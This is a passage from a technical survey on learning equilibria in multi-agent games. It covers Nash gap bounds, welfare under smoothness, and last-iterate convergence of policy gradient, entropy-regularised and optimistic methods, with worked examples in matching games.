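Agents that know their advantages can use a test that takes less computation. An agent's possible gain from deviating is at most its largest advantage in any state divided by $1-\gamma$, so if all advantages are small enough, the gap must be small. The test can greatly overestimate the gain because it assumes that a deviating agent would find the largest advantage at every step.

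Chen and colleagues also build the check into learning. Every agent computes a near-best response to the current joint policy, but only the agent with the largest gain keeps its change. When no agent can gain more than $\epsilon/2$ in this way, the current policy is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium and learning can stop. The drawback is that the agents no longer learn simultaneously and must compare their gains.

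All this matters less if the agents never stop learning and always play their current policies, because the averaged gap then bounds how far each agent falls short of its best responses on average over the run.

### Welfare and distance from equilibrium

Choosing the iterate with the smallest gap can also pick the wrong policy. In the matching-game run from $0.5+10^{-6}$, the starting policy has a gap of one millionth, and no later iterate has a smaller one until about step 116. Choosing the smallest gap found by step 110 would therefore return the starting policy, under which the agents match half the time, even though the policy at step 110 makes them match almost always.

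The mixed equilibrium near this start has a gap of zero but earns only half the best payoff. The loss is greater with more actions. If two agents try to match on one of ten actions, randomising evenly is still an equilibrium, but it earns only a tenth of the best payoff. Chen and colleagues call the Nash solution concept "inadequate" for problems where the agents' total value matters. They measure a policy's quality by its price of anarchy, which they define as its total value divided by the largest total value any joint policy achieves.

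A small gap does imply a decent total value under an extra condition on the game. Let $W(\pi)$ be the sum of the agents' values. Chen and colleagues call a Markov game $(\alpha,\beta)$-smooth if, for all joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$\sum_i V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}\;\ge\;\alpha W(\pi')-\beta W(\pi).$$

Take $\pi'$ to be the policy with the largest total, $W^*$. Each term on the left is at most agent $i$'s current value plus the Nash gap $g$, so with $n$ agents

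$$W(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha W^*-n\,g}{1+\beta}.$$

The matching game satisfies the condition with $\alpha=\beta=1/2$, which guarantees at least a third of the best total at any equilibrium, though the worst equilibrium earns half. Because the bound is linear in the gap, it can be averaged over a run, so the average gap bounds the agents' average total value without selecting an iterate.

A joint policy with a small gap can also be far from every exact equilibrium. Suppose an agent's first action earns 1 and its second earns 0.999, whatever the other agents do, and the agent always takes the second. Its gap is only 0.001, but in every equilibrium it always takes the first action, so its policy is as far from equilibrium as possible.

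Much more extreme cases exist with three players. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes games constructed by Etessami and Yannakakis in which some joint strategy has a doubly exponentially small gap, of the form $1/2^{2^{cn}}$ for games of size proportional to $n$, but is at distance almost 1 from every exact equilibrium. However, joint strategies sufficiently close to an equilibrium always have a small gap.

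*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) studies an added assumption, approximation stability, under which every joint strategy with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ lies within a distance $\Delta$ of an exact equilibrium. Even without such an assumption, if the gap tends to zero, so does the distance to the set of equilibria, because the gap is continuous and the set of policies is closed and bounded. But this argument doesn't show how fast the distance shrinks, and the policies could still drift along a continuous family of equilibria without settling on one.

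## When can the last policy itself be guaranteed?

A Nash gap that rises and falls can still have a last-iterate bound, which only has to fall towards zero and lie above the gap at every step. In the matching game, the gap of the run from $p=0.51$ rises for 21 steps but stays below $2.7/k$ at every step $k\ge 1$. Any gap that tends to zero has such a bound, because the largest gap from step $k$ onward never rises as $k$ grows. Stating a bound before the run is harder. The constant 2.7 is specific to the start at $p=0.51$, and for natural policy gradient in the matching game no single bound covers all starting points. Theorems about the last policy in potential games therefore give no rate, assume the agents start near an equilibrium, or change what the agents maximise.

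### Convergence without a rate

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the joint policy itself converges to a Nash equilibrium when every agent in a Markov potential game runs natural policy gradient (NPG) with a small constant step size. The proof assumes that every action starts with positive probability and that the fixed points of the update are isolated.

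1. The agents randomise independently, so the Fisher matrix of the joint policy splits into one block per agent. The separate updates are therefore the same as a single NPG update on the potential.
2. With a small enough step size, the potential rises at every step unless the policy is a fixed point. Since the potential is bounded, the run can only approach fixed points, and isolation leaves just one.
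3. Suppose that this fixed point were not an equilibrium. Some action would then have a positive advantage but zero probability in the limit. Close to the limit, however, each update would raise that action's probability, so it could not shrink to zero.

The last step gives no convergence rate because the neglected action must eventually recover, but its probability may be extremely small when the recovery begins.

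The step size must be below $(1-\gamma)^3/(27n^2A_{\max}^2M)$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions and $M\ge1$ is here the largest ratio between the shares of time that two joint policies spend in the same state. With eight agents, four actions each and $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is at most $3.6\times10^{-11}$. Fox and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001 in their experiment on the eight-agent facility game, more than two million times this limit, and the policies still settled. Zhang and colleagues also assume that stationary policies are isolated, and prove the same kind of convergence for step sizes up to $(1-\gamma)^2/(2n)$ if the one-step potential has a range of 1. With the same $n$ and $\gamma$, that is about $6\times10^{-6}$.

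In a second experiment, four agents travelled through a small network where crowded links gave lower rewards. Plain policy gradient took about 2,000 iterations to settle and NPG took about 50. With eight agents, NPG needed fewer than 100 iterations, while plain policy gradient needed more than 3,000 with only five agents. Fox and colleagues measured the distance to each run's own final policy, so the results show how quickly the agents stopped changing their policies, not how close they came to an equilibrium.

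Barakat and colleagues prove that the last policy's Nash gap tends to zero for projected gradient with exact gradients, without assuming that fixed points are isolated. Their conclusion is also weaker, since the gap can tend to zero while the policies keep drifting along a continuous family of equilibria.

Ding and colleagues prove that the last gap vanishes for two players who share every reward, and their algorithm also converges in two-player zero-sum Markov games. The players don't have to know which kind of game they are in. Each player combines an optimistic gradient step, a technique described below, with value estimates that change slowly. Cheung and Piliouras, cited by Ding and colleagues, report that neither ordinary nor optimistic multiplicative weights converges in both kinds of game. The only rate Ding and colleagues prove for their algorithm applies to the mean of the two players'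 summed gains, which shrinks as $T^{-1/6}$.

Single-agent policy gradient has last-iterate rates, and Barakat and colleagues explain why these do not carry over directly to multiple agents. The single-agent proofs use gradient domination, an inequality under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. With several agents, the inequality holds only for each agent separately, so a small gradient implies only a small Nash gap.

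### Starting near an equilibrium

The difficulty disappears in a small enough neighbourhood of some equilibria, even in games without a potential. Giannou and colleagues study strict equilibria, which are deterministic and where any change by one agent lowers its value to first order. Let $v(\pi)$ be the list of all agents' gradients, each taken with respect to the agent's own policy. Near a strict equilibrium $\pi^*$, there is a constant $\mu>0$ such that

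$$\langle v(\pi),\,\pi-\pi^*\rangle \;\le\; -\mu\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|.$$

The agents' gradients together point back towards $\pi^*$, and the pull does not fade as they get closer. In the matching game, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of action 1. For the equilibrium where both agents always choose it, the left side is

$$-(2y-1)(1-x)-(2x-1)(1-y),$$

which is negative whenever both probabilities are between one half and 1. For the mixed equilibrium it is $4(x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12)$. This is positive when both agents lean the same way, so learning carries them away.

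Giannou and colleagues also use a weaker condition, with $\|\pi-\pi^*\|^2$ on the right, for equilibria they call second-order stationary. They note that an equilibrium that meets only the weaker condition is not easy to construct. In one-state games, no mixed equilibrium meets either condition, because if one agent alone shifts probability between two actions it uses, its payoff stays the same and the left side is zero.

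The rates depend on what the agents observe. In the table, $n$ is the number of episodes, and the middle column gives the (expected) squared distance to the equilibrium.

| Feedback | Second-order stationary equilibrium | Strict equilibrium, with lazy projection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Geometric, with a constant step size | Exact after finitely many episodes |
| Noisy gradients, correct on average | Order $1/n$ | Exact after finitely many episodes |
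| Own rewards only | Order $1/\sqrt n$ | Exact after finitely many episodes |

With lazy projection, each agent adds up its gradient steps without projecting them and plays the projection of the total. Near a deterministic equilibrium, the total moves far beyond the boundary of the valid probabilities. A single misleading gradient then no longer changes the policy, whereas with ordinary projection it could move the policy away from the boundary. Agents that learn from their own rewards still mix a shrinking amount of exploration into their actual play, so their behaviour approaches the equilibrium without exactly reaching it.

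The finite number of episodes can be very large. If the step size shrinks as $n^{-p}$, the bound on the number of episodes grows as $c^{-1/(1-p)}$, where $c$ is the smallest payoff difference between equilibrium and other actions. With $p=0.75$, halving $c$ makes the bound 16 times larger.

These results hold only with high probability, and only when the agents start near the equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, or cycles that attract the learners, and an unlucky run of noise can drive the agents out of the neighbourhood for good. As a compromise for Markov potential games, Giannou and colleagues suggest keeping the step size constant for much of the training budget, as in the time-averaged theorems, and then shrinking it as $1/n$. They call this a heuristic because the constant phase does not guarantee that its last policy will be in the right neighbourhood.

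### Adding entropy to the objective

Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomising to each agent's reward. In a one-state game, agent $i$ maximises $r_i(\pi)+\tau\mathcal H(\pi_i)$, where $\mathcal H(\pi_i)=-\sum_a\pi_i(a)\log\pi_i(a)$ is the entropy of its policy and $\tau>0$ sets the weight of the bonus. An equilibrium of this regularised game is called a quantal response equilibrium. In it, each agent plays action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\bar r_i(a)/\tau)$, where $\bar r_i(a)$ is the action's expected reward against the other agents' policies. Better actions are therefore more likely, but every action has positive probability.

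The NPG update becomes

$$\pi_i^{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_i^k(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,\bar r_i^{\,k}(a)\big).$$

The exponent $1-\eta\tau$ shrinks the old log-probabilities at every step, so the influence of past rewards fades geometrically. Under the unregularised rule this influence never fades, which is why agents can be slow to return to an action they have learned to avoid.

Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, analyse this update in one-state potential games. The Nash gap is at most the gap in the regularised game plus $\tau\log|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, so a small $\tau$ keeps the bias small. To find an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, they set $\tau=\epsilon/(2\log|\mathcal A|)$, which takes order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps when the agents share every reward. Other methods need order $n|\mathcal A|\epsilon^{-2}$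 steps, where $n$ is the number of agents. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the entropy bound is smaller only if $n|\mathcal A|$ exceeds 100. The entropy bound does not require stationary policies to be isolated.

Cen and colleagues' theorem bounds the average of the gaps, although they write that the "average iterate" converges. Their inequalities also imply a bound for the last policy. The regularised potential rises at each step by at least a multiple of the squared size of the policy change, so these changes must tend to zero. The regularised gap is at most a geometrically fading term plus a weighted sum of recent changes, so it tends to zero too. In the long run, the Nash gap of the last policy is therefore at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|$, but this argument gives no rate.

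In the matching game, both agents play action 1 with the same probability $p$ at a regularised equilibrium, and the log-odds $L$ of $p$ satisfy $\tau L=\tanh(L/2)$. The table shows the solution that favours action 1, if there is one.

| $\tau$ | Probability of action 1 | Value without the entropy bonus | Nash gap | Bound $\tau\ln2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.07 |
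| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.912 | 0.042 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.855 | 0.752 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 or more |

When $\tau \geq 0.5$, the only regularised equilibrium is the uniform policy. Its Nash gap is zero because it is also the mixed equilibrium of the original game, but that equilibrium is poor.

Below $\tau=0.5$, the uniform policy remains an unstable equilibrium, and agents that start near it still leave slowly. At $\tau=0.1$ with the usual step size of 0.354, their distance from it grows by about 14% per step, slightly slower than the 18% without regularisation. Starting close enough to the uniform policy can therefore still delay the large gap to any chosen step, so mild entropy regularisation does not give a last-iterate rate that holds for all starts.

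*Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under strong regularisation, the last policy converges geometrically in every one-state game with rewards between 0 and 1, whether or not the game has a potential. The proof requires $\tau>2\sum_i|\mathcal A_i|$. The other agents' policies then affect an agent's update so weakly that the errors shrink by a constant factor at every step. If $\tau$ is twice this threshold and $\eta=1/\tau$, the bound on the regularised gap halves with each step.

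This guarantee requires regularisation so strong that the agents hardly respond to rewards. In the matching game, the threshold is $\tau=8$, although regularised play has a unique equilibrium from $\tau=0.5$. With three agents that have three, four and five actions, the threshold is 24. At that level, one action's probability can exceed another's by at most 4.3%, however different their rewards. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such an equilibrium does not approximate a Nash equilibrium.

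Their experiment used these three agents with independent random rewards. With little or no regularisation, learning failed to converge. At intermediate values of $\tau$, the regularised gap converged but sometimes rose along the way, and at larger values it fell at every step. Their theorem doesn't cover the intermediate values, which are of practical interest because less regularisation leaves less bias.

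In an experiment by Cen and colleagues, four agents with 20 actions each played a random potential game. With $\tau=0.01$ the agents approached the regularised equilibrium faster, but their Nash gap stalled. With $\tau=0.001$ they were slower and reached a much smaller Nash gap.

The log-barrier used by Zhang and colleagues raises the scores of neglected actions more strongly than the entropy term does. When an action's probability is one in a million, the entropy term adds about $14\eta\tau$ to its score in one NPG step, whereas the barrier with weight $\lambda$ adds at least $1{,}000{,}000\,\eta\lambda$. Their proof relies on this stronger effect, and they say they chose the barrier for technical reasons, not because it is better in practice. Their theorems bound the smallest or average gap over a run, so they don't guarantee the last policy either.

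### Damping the rotation in zero-sum games

Regularisation is more effective in zero-sum games, where the main obstacle is rotation. In matching pennies, one NPG step near the equilibrium multiplies the squared distance, measured in log-odds, by about $1+\eta^2$. With entropy regularisation, the factor becomes $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. For $\eta=\tau=0.1$, the squared distance then shrinks by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%. Regularisation adds no bias in this game because the regularised equilibrium is also uniform.

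For zero-sum games in general, Cai and colleagues report that a weight $\tau$ of order $\epsilon$ gives an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in order $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ steps. They object that this requires fixing the length of the run in advance and gives no guarantee for earlier policies. Any low-regret algorithm could provide a guarantee for the final step alone if the players ran it for $T-1$ steps and then played their averaged strategies once. Shrinking the weight during learning avoids both problems, but the known rate is then only about $T^{-1/4}$.

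Optimistic gradient methods damp the rotation without changing the game. Each player forecasts the next gradient by adding the latest change to the current one. Recall that $x$ and $y$ run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), with the equilibrium at zero. The updates are

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+2\eta\,(2y_k-y_{k-1}),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k-2\eta\,(2x_k-x_{k-1}).$$

Take $\eta=0.1$ and start at $x=0.5$, $y=0$, with no earlier movement.

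1. Neither player has a change to extrapolate, so the first step is an ordinary gradient step. Player 2 shifts towards tails and the pair moves to $(0.5,-0.1)$.
2. Player 1 has seen $y$ fall from 0 to −0.1 and forecasts −0.2. It lowers $x$ by 0.04, twice as much as under plain gradient, and the pair moves to $(0.46,-0.2)$.
3. Player 1 now forecasts −0.3 for $y$. Player 2 has seen $x$ fall and forecasts 0.42, so it shifts towards tails less than it otherwise would. The pair moves to $(0.40,-0.284)$.

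The distance from equilibrium is now 0.49. Plain gradient would have increased it to 0.53.

The geometry explains the difference. A plain gradient step follows the tangent of the circle around the equilibrium, so it ends outside the circle and increases the distance from the equilibrium by a fraction of about $2\eta^2$. But the gradient turns as the players move, and its change from one step to the next points towards the centre. Adding that change moves the players inward by about $4\eta^2$, which leaves a net contraction of about $2\eta^2$ per step.

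The exact long-run factor for the squared distance is

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-16\eta^2}}{2}$$

for step sizes up to 0.25. At $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.958, so the squared distance shrinks by about 4.2% per step, where plain gradient makes it grow by 4%. The distance falls by a factor of ten about every 108 steps.

The duality gap $|x|+|y|$ can still rise. In the three steps above it rises from 0.5 to 0.684, because it is larger when both players are away from zero. But it is at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance, so it oscillates below a bound that falls geometrically.

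This speed depends on the stakes. If the players win or lose $s$ instead of 1, each step shrinks the distance by a fraction of about $2\eta^2s^2$. After $T$ steps the duality gap is roughly $s\,e^{-2\eta^2s^2T}$ times a constant. The gap starts small when the stakes are very low and shrinks quickly when they are high, so the worst case lies in between, at $s=1/(2\eta\sqrt T)$, where the gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$.

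Although the iterates converge geometrically in every such game, no bound covering all of these games can improve on $T^{-1/2}$. Cai and colleagues report that 2022 proofs established this last-iterate rate for optimistic gradient and the closely related extragradient method, and that it matches earlier lower bounds. Anchored versions, which also pull each step back towards a fixed point with a weight that shrinks over time, reach order $1/T$, with constants that grow polynomially with the number of actions.

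### Making the average the last policy

Cai and colleagues obtain a $1/T$ rate in another way, by having the players play their averaged strategies, which already converge quickly in zero-sum matrix games. But the underlying algorithm needs the payoffs its actions would have earned against the opponent's original strategies, which the opponent no longer plays.

In round $t$, each player does the following.

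1. It gets a strategy $x^t$ from a standard learning algorithm that runs internally.
2. It plays the average $\bar x^t=\frac1t\sum_{k\le t}x^k$ and observes $\bar u^t$, the payoff of each of its actions against the opponent's average.
3. It computes $u^t=t\,\bar u^t-\sum_{k<t}u^k$ and passes this to the internal algorithm.

If payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, $\bar u^t$ is the average of the payoffs against the opponent's internal strategies, and the subtraction recovers the latest payoff exactly. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent's internal probabilities of heads are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. It plays the averages 0.5, 0.65 and 0.5, so heads gives player 1 expected payoffs of 0, 0.3 and 0. The second subtraction gives $2\times0.3-0=0.6$ and the third gives $3\times0-0.6=-0.6$, which are the payoffs of heads against 0.8 and 0.2. The internal algorithms therefore behave exactly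 as if the players had used them directly, and the last policy of the new procedure is the averaged policy of the old one.

With optimistic multiplicative weights as the inner algorithm, two players with $d$ actions each have a duality gap of at most $4\ln d/T$ at every step $T$, or about $18/T$ for $d=100$. Because this bound holds at every step, the average of the gaps over the first $T$ steps is also small, of order $\log d\,\log T/T$. Run on its own, optimistic multiplicative weights has no uniform last-iterate rate.

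The reduction works for two-player matrix games and for networks of players where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from pairwise games. It fails for most games with three or more players. Suppose that agent 1's payoff is 1 if agents 2 and 3 match and 0 otherwise. Agents 2 and 3 both internally choose A in round 1 and B in round 2, so their internal choices match in both rounds. But in round 2 they play the average of their internal choices, which is A or B with equal probability, so they match only half the time. Agent 1 then computes a payoff of $2\times0.5-1=0$ for the internal choices in round 2, although the correct payoff is 1. A similar problem arises in Markov games because values are not linear in the policies.

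Linearity alone is also not enough to reach a Nash equilibrium. The reduction applies to two-player coordination games, but averaging can turn good policies there into bad ones, which the players would then play. All players must also follow the procedure. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player whose regret grows faster than the theory allows should switch to a standard algorithm. The policies also change more slowly as play continues. In round 1,000, a new internal strategy has a weight of only 0.1% in the player's policy, so the procedure would adapt slowly if the game changed.

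### When players see only their own payoffs

With bandit feedback, a player learns only the payoff of the action it took. For the reduction, it must estimate $\bar u^t$ by playing the same strategy repeatedly, and multiplying the estimate by $t$ also multiplies its error. Cai and colleagues therefore divide learning into epochs. In epoch $t$, the players mix their averaged strategies with a share $1/t$ of uniform exploration and play the result for a number of rounds proportional to $d\,t^4$. Each action then gets on the order of $t^3$ samples, so the squared error is of order $1/t^3$. Multiplying the estimate by $t$ raises the squared error by a factor of $t^2$, to order $1/t$, and the sum of these terms over epochs grows only logarithmically.

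The gap in epoch $t$ is of order $1/t$, but reaching that epoch takes order $t^5$ rounds. The last-iterate rate after $T$ rounds is therefore about $T^{-1/5}$, with high probability. The previous rates were $T^{-1/8}$ with high probability and $T^{-1/6}$ in expectation.

Averaged strategies can reach a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ with the same feedback, so requiring the current strategy to be good means accepting a slower rate. Some of that slowdown is unavoidable. Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that players who learn without communicating and see only their own payoffs cannot guarantee a last-iterate rate better than $T^{-1/4}$ in zero-sum matrix games. The reduction's rate of $T^{-1/5}$ is slightly slower than that limit.
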